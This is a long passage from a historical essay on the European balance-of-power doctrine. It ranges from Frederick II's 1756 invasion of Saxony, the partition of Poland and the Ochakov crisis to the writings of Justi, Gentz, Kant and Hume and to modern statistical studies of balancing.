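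Frederick set out his case at more length in *Exposé des motifs, qui ont obligé Sa Majesté le Roi de Prusse* (1756). The title describes a war to forestall Vienna's designs, but the text begins with an injury that Vienna had supposedly already done. Austria had ceded Silesia to Prussia in 1742 and again in 1745, and the two sides had agreed to leave the province's trade as it stood in 1739 until they made new rules. Frederick complained that Vienna had begun to levy a 30 per cent duty in 1753. A tariff was a small reason for a general war, but he put it first because, in his telling, it showed that Austria kept its treaties only when forced to. Wolff had allowed this combination of a slight wrong and a large hostile plan by the same state a few years earlier.

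Frederick also followed a procedure close to the one Vattel published a year later for dealing with a neighbour who arms. He asked Vienna three times about its military preparations, the second time requesting a promise that it would not attack him that year or the next. A peaceful government could easily have made that promise, so Vienna's evasive reply was a bad sign. But Frederick had begun preparing his case before the reply arrived. *Entwürfe zu den Kriegsmanifesten* (1913), in the German edition of his works, contains drafts of manifestos against Austria and Saxony from July 1756. The third exchange ended only in September, when his army was already in Saxony. His questions may have been sincere, but by August he also needed the answers for his manifesto.

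Frederick had better evidence than most governments that start a war before they are attacked. Menzel, a clerk in the Saxon chancery, had for years let the Prussian envoy copy secret dispatches from a cabinet, using keys the envoy had ordered from Berlin. Frederick could not easily publish copies obtained this way, since Saxony would call them forgeries. So when his troops entered Dresden, he had officers seize the originals from the palace over the queen's protests, and the diplomat Ewald von Hertzberg used them in a published justification.

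The papers showed that Austria and Russia hoped to recover Silesia, that Saxony had agreed in 1745 to share in a division of Prussian lands, and that its ministers had kept encouraging Prussia's enemies. They did not include a Saxon promise to join an attack in 1756 or 1757. They were therefore good evidence of ill will but much weaker evidence of a plan involving Saxony. Frederick's real reason for taking Saxony was that it lay between Berlin and Bohemia and had joined his enemies after he marched through it in 1744.

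Frederick had defended preventive war in print sixteen years before. The last chapter of his *Anti-Machiavel* (1740; in a German edition, *Anti-Machiavell oder Prüfung von Machiavell's Fürsten*) discusses negotiations and the just causes of war. Besides wars of defence and wars over disputed rights, he approved of wars of precaution, which he admitted were offensive but considered just. He argued that when a power becomes so great that it seems about to flood the world, a prudent ruler builds dikes while he still can. In his view, it is better to fight while one can still choose between peace and war than to wait until declaring war would only postpone one's ruin.

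Very little of this appears in the manifestos of 1756. The *Anti-Machiavel* treats excessive greatness as enough to justify a war and does not mention tariffs or evasive ambassadors. As king, Frederick wrote about broken articles, secret designs and a refusal to give assurances. He may have changed his mind, but more likely he knew which argument would persuade other courts. If so, the manifestos are evidence against a general right to attack a growing power, because the ruler who had defended that right most openly did not rely on it when he needed to justify a war.

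Frederick had decided for himself that he was justified in invading Saxony, but Saxony belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, whose institutions could respond. In January 1757 the Imperial Diet at Regensburg voted for armed action against him as a breaker of the peace. The Diet was hardly impartial, since Austria had great influence in it. Frederick ignored the vote, but it added the Empire to his enemies.

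The invasion also strengthened the coalition that Frederick feared. His minister Podewils had warned him in July that the Austrians and Russians could do nothing before the next year, that much might change by then, and that an attack would oblige their allies to help them. France had promised Austria only defensive help, but after the attack on Saxony it agreed in 1757 to fight for Austria's recovery of Silesia. Frederick's defenders can reply that Vienna and St Petersburg were planning an offensive for 1757, and that Saxony's money and soldiers made him stronger. His war was therefore close to pre-emptive against Austria, but preventive at best against Saxony.

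The fighting in Germany lasted more than six years and changed no borders. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Who won the Seven Years' War?* stresses that the European settlements of 1763, including the peace of Hubertusburg between Prussia, Austria and Saxony, restored the prewar position rather than using it as a starting point for bargaining. Frederick kept Silesia, which he said he had been defending, and the Saxons, who had paid for a good part of his war, got their country back.

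### Poland, 1772

By 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottomans and seemed likely to take the provinces of Moldavia and Wallachia on the Danube. Austria threatened to fight over this. Frederick, Russia's ally, did not want to join such a war, so he promoted an arrangement in which Russia would take Polish territory instead, and Austria and Prussia would take matching pieces of Poland. According to Andersen, the partners explicitly justified the partition as a way of securing the balance in view of Russia's gains.

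When one of three rival states gains a province, the other two feel less safe. They can try to make it give the province back, which may mean war, or they can each take a province too. Early in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed that their shares of Poland should be equal, and in August they signed the partition treaties.

The shares were unequal in both area and population. On one common estimate, Russia took about 92,000 square kilometres with 1.3 million people, Austria 83,000 with more than 2.6 million, and Prussia 36,000 with about 580,000. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it joined East Prussia to the rest of the kingdom and included the lower Vistula, the river that carried Poland's grain to the sea. The governments could call the result equal only by weighing the strategic value of a river against the number of taxpayers in Galicia, and no outsider could verify that calculation.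 The treaties of 1713 had also referred to a just or equal balance without naming a unit of measurement.

In their public statements, the three courts complained of Poland's anarchy, which Russia had done much to encourage, and revived old claims to the lands they wanted. Nobody accused Poland of being too strong. The courts then had the Polish parliament approve the loss in 1773, while foreign troops were in Warsaw. These efforts suggest they did not think the balance of power alone gave them good title. They used it to explain why their shares should be equal, but relied on inheritance and consent for the right to take any land.

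The three powers that profited from the partition of Poland were also the only ones to judge it. Their bargain kept the peace among them, after Austria and Russia had come close to war in 1771. It was a success if only wars between great powers are counted, but Poland lost nearly a third of its territory, and its neighbours took the rest in 1793 and 1795.

In the *Annual Register* for 1772, Edmund Burke described Europe as a commonwealth whose parts should remain "independent, though unequal in power" (quoted in Andersen). On this view the balance protects the existence of weak states, whereas in the partition of Poland it protected only the strong ones from each other's gains. Neither was an eccentric reading of the term, but no government outside the partition used force to defend Burke's.

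### The British Mutiny Acts

In Britain the balance of power appeared in the Mutiny Acts, whose preambles explained what the army was for. A standing army in peacetime was illegal without Parliament's consent, which Parliament gave through these short-term laws, soon renewed every year.

The dates come from a speech by Lord Elcho in Hansard's *HC Deb 30 March 1868 vol 191 cc556-9*. By his account, the stated purposes of the act of 1689 were defending the Protestant religion and "reducing" Ireland, and the act of 1690 added the war against France. The act of 1701 included the liberties of Europe. In 1714 the purposes were to guard the king and suppress a rebellion. The phrase "the preservation of the balance of power in Europe" first appeared in the act of 1727, fourteen years after Utrecht and in a year when Spanish troops were besieging the British in Gibraltar.

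The reference to the balance of power lasted about 140 years. *Mutiny Act 1866* still gives the balance as a reason for keeping 138,117 men. A committee of the Commons struck the words out in March 1868, and Elcho's motion to restore them failed, so the act of 1867 must have been the last to include them. The preamble of *Mutiny Act 1870* lists only the safety of the kingdom and the defence of the crown's possessions.

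These preambles belonged to domestic law and gave Britain no rights against other countries. They named no enemy and stated a purpose, as the recital in Article II had done in 1713. They show that Parliament thought the balance a respectable reason to pay for an army, but not how much members believed in it, because clerks can copy a formula from one year's bill to the next without anybody thinking about it. Even in 1868 members disagreed about the words. Hansard records that Elcho thought them true and asked why else the army had gone to the Crimea. Sir John Pakington, the war secretary, was surprised that anyone had troubled to remove words that "meant so very little", and more surprised that anyone wanted them back.

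### Ochakov, 1791

The annual act contained the phrase "balance of power" in 1791, when the Commons had to decide whether to risk a war to preserve that balance. The Ottomans had declared war on Russia in 1787 to recover earlier losses, and in 1788 the Russians captured Ochakov, a fortress near the mouth of the Dnieper on the Black Sea, which hardly anyone in London noticed. Three years later Catherine II was ready to give up other conquests but insisted on keeping Ochakov, arguing that the Ottomans had begun the war. Prussia and the government of William Pitt the Younger demanded that she return it. On 28 March 1791 Pitt asked the Commons for money to enlarge the fleet.

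In a chapter on the crisis, Andersen describes other interests behind the demand. The British navy depended on timber and other stores from Russia, and ministers hoped to buy them from Poland instead. Prussia controlled the Vistula, so Britain needed its goodwill, and Prussia wanted to limit Russian and Austrian gains. These interests don't make the balance a false reason for the demand, but they show it was not the only one.

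The opposition attacked the argument. Charles James Fox said that if the balance was in danger, ministers should show how and say whom Russia meant to attack. He was in effect asking for evidence of hostile will as well as power, which Vattel had also required. Charles Grey, the future prime minister, accepted that the balance was worth preserving but thought ministers were taking the principle too far by applying it to the Black Sea. William Windham called the balance "a pretext so extensive, that it applied to every thing".

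Sir Philip Francis came closest to a lawyer's objection. He asked why, if the balance was a common cause, Britain should take the lead in defending it while the continental states, much nearer to Russia, stood aside. Unless the rule was general, he argued, "we have no right to the instant use of it". By this standard, states show that they accept a rule by accepting the burdens it imposes, and very few were willing to do so over Ochakov.

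Members also disagreed about which countries belonged to the balance. Burke said that it was new to include the Ottoman empire. Pitt replied in 1792 that statesmen had done so since the reign of Francis I of France, and cited Montesquieu. There were precedents for both views. Andersen reports that in 1699 the French and Austrian diplomats Torcy and Sinzendorf had expressly agreed that Habsburg expansion in eastern Europe did not concern the balance. The people who applied the principle therefore had wide discretion over which territories it covered.

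Pitt gave way in April without losing a vote. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ochakov crisis*, he defended himself weakly, his majority shrank, and the foreign secretary, the duke of Leeds, resigned over the retreat. The public could not see why the fortress mattered to Britain when Russia had already reached the Black Sea by taking the Crimea in 1783. Merchants worried about their trade with Russia, and a satirical print of 1791, reproduced in History Today's *Pitted Against the Bear*, shows Pitt as a "political warrior" mowing it down. Russia kept Ochakov when it made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792.

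A few weeks later the opposition moved to censure the ministers. Grey argued that they had either abandoned the balance to danger, if Russia's possession of Ochakov threatened it, or armed for nothing. Grant, a member who supported the government, answered the claim that Russia was independent and could judge for itself. He said this went too far, because it meant that no danger to the balance could ever justify interference.

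Pitt defended the principle in general terms. He argued that if another power's growth endangers a country or its ally, that country should try to check it. He admitted that the principle had sometimes led to war, but thought that on the whole it made wars of ambition rarer and less destructive. He also said that for a state acting to preserve the balance, it did not much matter which side had been the aggressor in the original quarrel. This was a remarkable concession, since the Ottomans had started the war and even Vattel had required an injury. The Commons rejected the censure by 244 votes to 116.

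Andersen concludes that the balance could no longer justify an expensive foreign policy because the opposition had learned to dismiss it as an abstraction at odds with Britain's real interests. Fox did argue this, but Grey, one of the most effective critics, accepted the principle and denied only that it covered Ochakov, and most members voted with Pitt. Ochakov's distance, the value of trade with Russia and Pitt's inability to say what Britain would gain explain his retreat at least as well. The outcry was also partly organised by Fox's group, which worked with the Russian ambassador, Vorontsov, to influence the press.

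Russia was the strongest of the four accused powers, and it suffered nothing. Catherine's ambassador had assured the British that she had no intention of destroying the balance, and she condemned their terms as an attempt to dictate to an independent sovereign. Pitt had to persuade Parliament, which controlled the money, before he could act to protect the balance, whereas Frederick had been able to make the decision himself in 1756.

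### Austria and the control of a word

Andersen's account of Ochakov is part of a much longer study, in which he follows the phrase "balance of power" through parliamentary debates, pamphlets, speeches and treaties, from English politics in the mid-seventeenth century to American universities in the twentieth. For disputes in which people used the phrase, he examines what they connected it with and what this allowed them or their opponents to say next. His most striking case is Austria at Utrecht.

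A pamphlet of 1701 written on Austria's behalf, *The Fable of the Lion's Share*, argued that only an archduke on the throne of Spain could restore the balance against France, and it invited England to lead the effort. The English already liked to describe themselves as holding the balance, and appeals from abroad reinforced this view of their role. Andersen thinks that Austria later suffered for treating England as the authority on the balance, because it was then hard for the Austrians to object when an English government decided that the balance required something else.

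After the Tories took office in 1710 and the archduke became Emperor Charles VI in 1711, the new ministers presented the balance as a principle that applied to any overgrown power, including Austria. In 1712 the imperial publicist Jean Dumont replied in *Les Soupirs de l'Europe*, answering the English with their own speeches from the start of the war. He added a family tree to prove the emperor's hereditary right to Spain.

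Dumont needed both arguments because the German princes expected the emperor to defend his dynasty's legal rights, while the British and Dutch wanted to hear about the safety of Europe. But the more he insisted on the emperor's inheritance, the more he seemed to confirm that Charles was fighting for his family. An anonymous pamphlet of November 1712, written as if by a Dutchman, asked Count Sinzendorf, the emperor's envoy at Utrecht, whether excessive power was dangerous only when it was not in Austrian hands. It cited Swift's *Conduct of the Allies* as its authority, so an argument that Swift had made for British members of parliament was now being used against Austria at an international congress.

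Andersen claims too much when he says that he can explain Austria's isolation without appealing to anyone's real beliefs or to the distribution of material power. He himself reports that the British government secretly ordered its general not to fight and left its allies to carry on the war alone. Charles could not have conquered Spain without British ships and money, however well he used the language of balance. He also did rather well despite losing the argument, since the settlement gave him Milan, Naples and the southern Netherlands. The pamphlets do show that the meaning of "balance" could change during a war, and that a government which had accepted another as its interpreter could not easily object. That made the British desertion easier to defend, though it probably did not cause it.

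Private papers do not always show what a government believed. In February 1699 Louis XIV wrote to his ambassador in London that he knew how alarmed Europe would be to see his power rise above that of the house of Austria. Andersen takes the letter as a sign of how strong the idea had become. It was confidential, so Louis had less reason to pose than in a manifesto. But he was also telling a negotiator what to say to William III, and twenty-one months later he accepted the whole Spanish inheritance for his grandson.

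## The pamphlet debate on whether a balance could be known or enforced

Governments that appealed to the balance of power assumed that somebody could tell when Europe was balanced, and that keeping it balanced was good for peace. From 1713, critics denied both assumptions. Many of these critics, and many of the writers who answered them, worked for a government with a stake in the matter.

### Whether anyone can weigh a state

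In 1744 Ludwig Martin Kahle, Schmauss's colleague at Göttingen, published a dissertation on the balance. It came out in French the same year, with a title describing the balance as the rule of peace and war. According to Andersen, Kahle held that states had a duty as well as a right to preserve the balance, that a state might have to give up territory for its sake, and that others might fight a preventive war to protect it. He even thought that a sudden growth of wealth at home could justify interference. In the invented case of the king and the republic, a boom in the king's textile trade might be enough, even if he had not doubled his army or inherited a province.

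A rule of this kind requires a measure of power. Scholars at Göttingen produced what they called statistics, which described each state's laws, government and interests. But they spent little time counting armies or revenues, so their surveys were of little use for ranking states by strength. Even with more counting, anyone comparing states would have had to decide which figures mattered. On a common modern reckoning, Prussia in 1740 was about tenth in Europe by territory and thirteenth by population, but third or fourth by the size of its army.

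Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi, a writer on public administration who had recently moved from Austrian to Prussian service, attacked Kahle's doctrine in *Die Chimäre des Gleichgewichts von Europa* (The Chimera of the Balance of Europe, 1758). Frederick II's enemies were justifying their war against him by saying that his invasion of Saxony had upset the balance. Justi answered that there was no balance to upset. He thought a state's power rested solely on the wisdom and perfection of its government. As Rüdiger shows in *Vom Gleichgewicht der Mächte zum ›geschlossenen Handelsstaat‹*, Justi refused to measure power by territory, population or the size of the army. He compared a well-run state to a machine whose wheels all fit together, with the ruler as the mainspring.

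Justi concluded that if a state's strength lies in good government, nobody can measure it, because an envoy can count regiments but can hardly tell whether a king promotes his officials on merit. He also concluded that if states may attack a neighbour for being strong, they may attack it for being well governed. Every ruler who improved his courts and farms would give the others grounds for war, and all of them would have to keep one another weak. Justi called this a "reciprocal slavery".

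The first conclusion is weaker. Justi wrote that a good government increases population, trade and wealth, and in a sequel of 1759 he said that a state's strength rests on the number of its people, which a census can count. So good government may cause strength without being the only sign of it. The second conclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone can measure power. If anything, accurate figures would make things worse, since envious neighbours could see who was succeeding.

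Friedrich von Gentz answered the measurement objection in his *Fragments upon the Political Balance* (1806). By then he had left Prussian service for Austrian and was urging Europe to resist Napoleon. He defined the balance as an arrangement in which no state can violate another's independence or essential rights without meeting effective resistance from some quarter, and so endangering itself. Vattel's definition is similar. In an extract printed in *Friedrich von Gentz*, he complains that the image of a pair of scales had misled people into thinking the doctrine's supporters wanted states "measured, weighed and rounded off" until they were equal. Kronenbitter (2009), in *Friedenserklärung*, adds that Gentz thought "counterweights" a better name. Gentz expected the powers to keep swaying, but within limits.

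Gentz also set out maxims, which the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1823 quotes in its article *Balance of Power*. The first is that no state may become able to coerce all the rest together, and the second is that any majority of the others should be able to coerce a state that breaks the rules. Suppose five powers have strengths of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The strongest faces a combined 70, and the three weakest together have 45, so both maxims hold. They would still hold if spies had underrated the strongest by a quarter and its true strength were 40. If the strengths are instead 45, 20, 15, 12 and 8, the other four together have 55, which satisfies the first maxim, but the three weakest have only 35, which fails the second. If spies have again underrated the strongest by a quarter, its true strength is 60 and the first maxim fails too.

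Gentz's reply works when no state is close to dominance, because rough figures are then good enough, but it is weakest when one is close and governments most need accurate figures. Comparing the states' power in this way also only works if the other states would act together and the stronger side would win. A 2019 chapter on the Security History Network's site restates Justi's doubt in modern terms, arguing that there are no objective standards for measuring power and that the means of power do not predict who will win.

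The *Britannica* article largely accepts Justi's second point. A state may "fairly and honourably increase her power by wise legislation", and a war to stop it would be a war against the arts that spread peace and happiness. Its neighbours may only watch it and draw their alliances closer. They may go to war only if there is "actual encroachment somewhere". The article therefore abandons Kahle's claim that growing wealth could justify interference.

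But the article also quotes Gentz's maxim that if a state becomes strong enough to defy all the others through lucky circumstances, without any violence, they should try every means "which political wisdom can devise" to reduce its power. Political wisdom might exclude war, but the maxim doesn't explicitly rule it out. Another edition of *Balance of Power* includes Bacon's sentence that a just fear is a just cause of preventive war. Although the article argues against attacking a blameless neighbour, a minister who wanted to do so could have found support in it.

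### Truces or security

The abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French clergyman who had worked for one of the French negotiators at Utrecht, raised a different objection. In his *Project for Making Peace Perpetual in Europe* (1713), he argued that a balance between the houses of France and Austria could produce only truces. A ruler who later felt strong enough could break a treaty, because no higher authority existed to enforce it. Both sides also had to pay for armies and allies just to maintain the balance.

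Saint-Pierre proposed a league with a common tribunal. The sovereigns of Europe would accept their existing borders and send deputies to a permanent assembly with twenty-four votes. The assembly would settle their disputes, provisionally by a simple majority and finally by three-quarters. If a ruler took up arms on his own or defied a judgment, the others would make war on him until he disarmed, and then make him pay for the war. A republic that feared a king would bring its complaint to the assembly, where the king could answer it, instead of judging its own case.

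The plan suited France because it would have let the country keep Louis's conquests and confirmed a Bourbon on the Spanish throne. It also relied on the balance more than Saint-Pierre admitted, in effect adding a court to it. The league could coerce a member only if the others together were stronger than he was, which is Gentz's first maxim.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau edited the late Saint-Pierre's papers and published a summary of the plan in 1761. He agreed with much of the diagnosis and described Europe as just solid enough that no one could conquer it, but loose enough to stay in constant agitation. His doubts about the remedy were published only in 1782, after his death. He thought that rulers wanted to extend their power abroad and make it more absolute at home, and that each aim helped the other. They would oppose a tribunal because it would frustrate both aims, and their ministers would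 oppose it because war made ministers indispensable.

Saint-Pierre had expected rulers to see that peace was in their real interest. Rousseau replied that rulers follow their apparent interest, so they could reject even a perfectly reasonable plan. He concluded that only force could establish such a league, and that the upheaval might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for centuries. If Rousseau was right, Saint-Pierre's criticism of the balance stands, but his alternative was not available.

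Gentz had a more principled objection to a tribunal. In a passage that Kronenbitter quotes, he wrote that states which recognise a higher judge are no longer independent, and that the only real sanction behind their treaties is their own morality. The book *Friedrich von Gentz* compares the role of his balance in international society roughly to that of courts and an executive within a state. The comparison has a weakness, since a judge is not supposed to gain from the verdict, whereas the powers that punished an overmighty neighbour usually divided some of his land among themselves.

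Gentz later conceded part of the argument. After 1815 he wrote that a general union under five leading powers had replaced the principle of counterweights, which had "too often" troubled and bloodied Europe for three centuries. His complaint was as strong as Saint-Pierre's, but his union had no tribunal, and the five powers directed it.

### The house and the sparrow

In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant dismissed the idea that a balance of power could bring lasting peace. He compared it to a house in a story by Swift, built so perfectly according to the laws of equilibrium that it collapsed as soon as a sparrow landed on it.

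Two deaths during the dispute over the Spanish succession had the sparrow's effect. A small boy's death undid the first partition treaty in 1699, and the Emperor Joseph's death in 1711 made the allies' candidate for Spain a danger to Europe. A defender could reply that Gentz never wanted an exact equilibrium, so the sparrow image does not apply to his theory. The Security History Network chapter compares the Utrecht settlement to an arch instead of a pair of scales. An arch's stones hold one another up, and it can bear moderate extra weight.

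Both sides have a point, because a balance of power may preserve the independence of most states while doing little to keep them at peace. The deaths of 1699 and 1711 disrupted plans for peace, as Kant's comparison suggests they would. But no ruler became master of Europe as a result, and preventing that was Gentz's main concern.

Kant's position looks stranger beside his *Doctrine of Right* (1797). In section 56 he considers states in a state of nature, with no common law or court over them. There a state may go to war when it believes another has injured it. It may also act when merely threatened, in either of two ways. One is that another state begins to arm first, which gives rise to a "right of prevention". The other is that a state grows alarmingly powerful by acquiring territory. This wrongs the weaker state before the stronger one has done anything to it, and the weaker may lawfully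 attack. Kant derives the right to a balance of power from this.

Under Kant's section 56, the republic could attack the king either for doubling his army or for gaining a province. Vattel would first have looked for signs of ill will, but Kant does not require any, which puts him closer to Gentili than to any of the jurists he dismissed as "sorry comforters". The only growth in power Kant mentions is growth in territory, so Justi's well-governed state might still be safe from attack.

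The two texts are consistent if one distinguishes what a state may do from what will bring peace. Kant thought that a condition without courts was itself wrong, and that states had a duty to leave it. Until they did, he held in section 61, all their rights were provisional. In section 56 he describes what a state may do while nobody else can protect it, without recommending that it live that way. The section also helps to explain the collapse of Swift's house. As under Gentili's rule, a king whose neighbour may attack him for growing has reason to strike first, and under section 56 both are within their rights. Kant's remedy was a federation of states, though without the power of coercion that Saint-Pierre had proposed.

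A passage in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) is harder to reconcile with section 56. Kant asks whether weaker states may unite to attack a power that has grown formidable but has not injured them. He answers that they may not, because announcing such a policy would defeat it. The great power would attack first or divide its enemies. Perhaps Kant was testing the policy as a public rule in 1795 and describing a bare permission in 1797, or he may have changed his mind. In either case, the 1795 passage is the better guide for a government deciding what to announce, since it concerns what happens once the strong state hears of the policy.

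### Pretext and excess

British politicians had complained that the balance was being abused long before philosophers did. In 1726 William Wyndham told the Commons that Britain, like Penelope, was forever weaving and unravelling the same web, raising the emperor to depress France and then depressing the emperor. A pamphlet of 1744, which Andersen attributes to Lord Chesterfield, calls the balance "an Ideal Chimera" that corrupt ministers had introduced to fleece their countrymen, but its author appeals to the balance a few pages later.

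The Treasury's books for July 1742 record a payment to the minister of Maria Theresa, queen of Hungary and heir to the Austrian lands. The payment was part of £500,000 for supporting the house of Austria and "restoring the balance of power in Europe".

The Scottish philosopher David Hume saw the end of the War of the Austrian Succession as secretary to a British general on a mission to Vienna and Turin. His essay *Of the Balance of Power* (1752) defends the principle as common sense. He says the Greeks practised it, whereas Rome's neighbours failed to unite and lost their freedom one after another. He also credits it with containing France, which had won four of the last five general wars without greatly enlarging its territory.

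Hume then blames his own country for carrying the principle too far. He argues that Britain began its wars with France justly but fought on out of obstinacy and passion, when it could have had the peace terms of 1697 in 1692, those of Utrecht in 1708, and those of 1748 in 1743. Britain's allies had learned to count on British strength as their own and so refused reasonable offers. Hume's example is Maria Theresa, whom a vote in the Commons had made "inflexible". Britain had also mortgaged its revenues for wars in which it was only an accessory. Hume attributes more than half of the wars with France, and all of the public debt, to "our own imprudent vehemence".

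By Hume's dates, the needless fighting comes to five, four and five years, or fourteen out of about twenty-six. But the peace talks at Geertruidenberg, before Utrecht, took place in 1710, not 1708, which reduces the total to twelve, a little under half. His estimate also assumes that each French offer was sincere and that the peace would have lasted. Even so, the complaint is plausible. A rule on when a government can start a war for the balance may not establish when it should stop, and neither Vattel nor the treaties dealt well with that problem.

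Hume feared that excessive intervention abroad would lead to indifference. He wrote that the Athenians had meddled in every quarrel in Greece, realized their mistake, and then stopped caring about foreign affairs altogether.

Justi made the broader accusation that the doctrine of the balance made reason of state look respectable. He compared reason of state, the practice of excusing any act by the state's interest, to a Catholic indulgence that forgives every sin and crime. He offered to recant publicly if anyone could name a state that had gone to war solely for the balance. This challenge is weaker than it sounds, because states nearly always have several motives, and a defender of the balance would say that preserving it is in each state's own interest. Rüdiger also quotes a better argument from Justi, that Austria's acquisition of Naples, Sicily, Milan and the Netherlands had caused less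 stir in Europe than the founding of the Ostend Company, an Austrian trading venture that competed with the British and Dutch. If governments had cared chiefly about the balance, the provinces would presumably have alarmed them more.

The fuller version of the *Britannica* article, *Balance of Power*, replies that any human institution is open to abuse, and that critics should have to show that it is "wholly useless" to care about the safety of one's neighbours. That standard is too strict, since Hume thought the principle useful and still believed that Britain had wasted years of war on it. The article's argument about deterrence is better. A ruler who knows that all his neighbours are watching, and that a first success will only bring him more enemies, has less reason to start a war. On this view, wars for the balance sacrifice a smaller present good for a greater future one, and they should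 become rarer as rulers learn to expect resistance.

As evidence, the article claims that for nearly three centuries no European state, however small, had lost its independence through outside violence. It condemns the partition of Poland in 1772 as a betrayal of the system that had produced this record. Its main example is Geneva, which prospered next to France while Louis XIV sent his armies into Italy. Many small states did survive, but the record was not as clean as the article claims. Louis took the free city of Strasbourg in 1681 and kept it, and the republic of Siena never recovered its independence after an imperial and Spanish army conquered it in 1555.

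### What a partisan argument can prove

Readers at the time knew these authors had employers. In 1745 the Prussian Christian Friedrich Stisser complained that Kahle had passed off a political tract as scholarship, and that he had attacked France while ignoring what the Habsburgs had done. Andersen reads the book as a defence of George II, Kahle's ruler, and an attack on Frederick. But the French translation appeared in Berlin as well as Göttingen and was dedicated to a Prussian minister, so Kahle's allegiance may have been less simple.

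Justi's loyalties are easier to follow than his views on universal monarchy, the outcome that the balance was supposed to prevent. When French writers accused Britain, Prussia's ally, of destroying the balance of trade and sea power, he published his second pamphlet to call that balance a chimera too. But he had written an essay on universal monarchy in 1747, and *Justi's Essay on Universal Monarchy* admits that this earlier essay makes his position puzzling. The introduction to *Lettres inédites de Frédéric Gentz a Sir Francis d'Ivernois* says that Gentz defended England's political interests and was paid for it.

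The pamphleteers' political loyalties do not refute their arguments. Justi claimed that a right to attack a state for being strong punishes good government. That claim applies to a reformed Austria as much as to Prussia, and it would be just as sound if an Austrian had made it. Arguments of this kind can show that a doctrine has consequences its supporters would not accept, or that it depends on a measurement nobody can make.

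Who employed a writer matters more when he reports facts or motives. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, judge that the phrase has always been more useful in polemic than in analysis. A statement is more credible when it does not help the writer's side, as when Hume criticised Britain. Another example is a memorandum of February 1815 by Gentz, the secretary of the Congress of Vienna. He wrote that the fine phrases about a lasting peace based on a just division of forces served to calm the peoples, and that the real purpose was to divide the spoils among the victors.

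The *Britannica* article claims that the balance makes war rarer. Testing this would require comparing what happened when states resisted a rising power early with what happened when they waited. Hume came closest to doing this, discussing three wars and giving his own estimate of when each should have ended.

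## Statistics and bargaining models on whether acting early prevents wars or causes them

Political scientists have tested claims about the balance of power by counting alliances and wars over several centuries. They have also built mathematical models of how a rising state and a declining one bargain. The counts are fairly good evidence of when states resisted a strong power, but much weaker evidence of whether resisting early led to fewer wars than waiting would have.

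### Coalitions against land powers

In 2005 Jack Levy and William Thompson published a study of whether Europe's great powers, from 1495 onward, formed coalitions against the strongest land power, a practice political scientists call balancing. Their follow-up paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), summarises the finding that great powers systematically balanced against a land power that came close to dominating Europe, but not against a leading land power that was weaker than that.

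The duke of Berry's and Gentz's idea of balance, which let one state be the strongest, fits this pattern better than Kahle's, in which almost any growth might call for a response.

However, the study covers alliances rather than wars, so it does not show whether the coalitions kept the peace. The Grand Alliance of 1701 is a textbook case of balancing, and its members were at war within eight months. Comparing years with and without coalitions would not settle the question either, because the danger that leads states to form a coalition may also lead to war without one.

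The results also depend on what a researcher counts. Austria and Russia fought Napoleon in 1805 while Prussia stayed neutral. Prussia and Russia fought him in 1806 while Austria stayed out, and in 1807 Russia became his ally. There were several coalitions in these years, but a researcher who counts the great powers that stood aside will find a failure to balance.

### Why sea powers met less resistance

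After the Cold War no coalition of great powers formed against the United States, although it was stronger than any rival had ever been. Many scholars saw this as a puzzle for balance-of-power theory. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, replied that the theory had never applied to the leading sea power. They found that over five centuries coalitions against a dominant state were frequent in Europe but much rarer in the worldwide contest among maritime states. The more power the leading sea state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Great powers allied with it more often than against it.

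Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. A large army can cross a frontier, occupy a country, depose its ruler and impose new institutions. A sea power usually has a smaller army and wants access to markets, which it can often get without governing anyone, or at least any other great power. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they resent invasion far more. They may also gain from its friendship, through trade, help against a threatening neighbour, or a share of the spoils if they expect it to win a war.

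Vattel's definition of the equilibrium covers dominance at sea as well as on land. If governments had been acting on a general legal rule, they should have combined against the leading sea power about as readily as against the leading land power. The rule was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why governments responded differently. It may still have helped to form coalitions against land powers, which governments already feared.

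Vattel's remark that English fleets alarmed nobody thus seems more plausible than it did to his French readers, though it was never quite true. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain in the American war, and in 1780 Russia organised a league of neutral states against British searches at sea. The finding also applies only to great powers. A British trading company took control of Bengal after 1757, and Bengal's rulers had good reason to fear a sea power's army.

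Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue that navies let a state fight farther from home, and that the mobility and stealth of ships make the state's priorities harder to read and the local balance of power easier to misjudge. A government that sees a fleet leave port may not know where it is going, whereas an army massing on a frontier has fewer possible targets. A leading sea power may therefore provoke fewer hostile alliances but still end up in wars through miscalculation.

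### Other periods and evenly matched rivals

In their 2007 paper, Levy and Thompson attributed their European and maritime patterns to a distinctive set of arrangements in the last five centuries that probably does not generalise. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues used case studies, not statistics, to study much older systems of states in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). They found no general tendency towards balance across more than two thousand years. Rome's rise, which Hume had cited, is one counterexample to balancing. Another is China, where the state of Qin defeated the last of its six main rivals in 221 BC and ruled them all.

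Such cases don't show that resistance is useless, since a state that wants to dominate can also bribe its neighbours or set them against one another, and sometimes it does this better than they unite against it. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, Nexon concluded that at most a weak version of the theory could be saved. He explained in a blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), that the weak version separates the mechanisms described by Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance, from Waltz's predictions about the whole system. Under this version, states may arm and form alliances against a threat without producing a balance.

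Even if a balance results, it may not bring peace. On the traditional view, two equally strong states are both too unsure of winning to fight. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued instead that war is most likely when a rising state draws level with the dominant one. William Moul tested a combination of these ideas on the European great powers from 1815 to 1939. He accepts the traditional premise that power is hard to measure, but expects great powers that are not separated from each other to fight as they approach parity. He argues that only this combined theory explains how often great powers fought and how large their wars became.

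Building up the weaker side early can prevent a war if parity keeps the peace, but it could cause one if parity is dangerous. Justi and Gentz had argued over whether the power of states could be measured, but neither had considered that two states might be most likely to fight when an accurate measurement showed them to be equal.

### Attacks on states that others expect to grow

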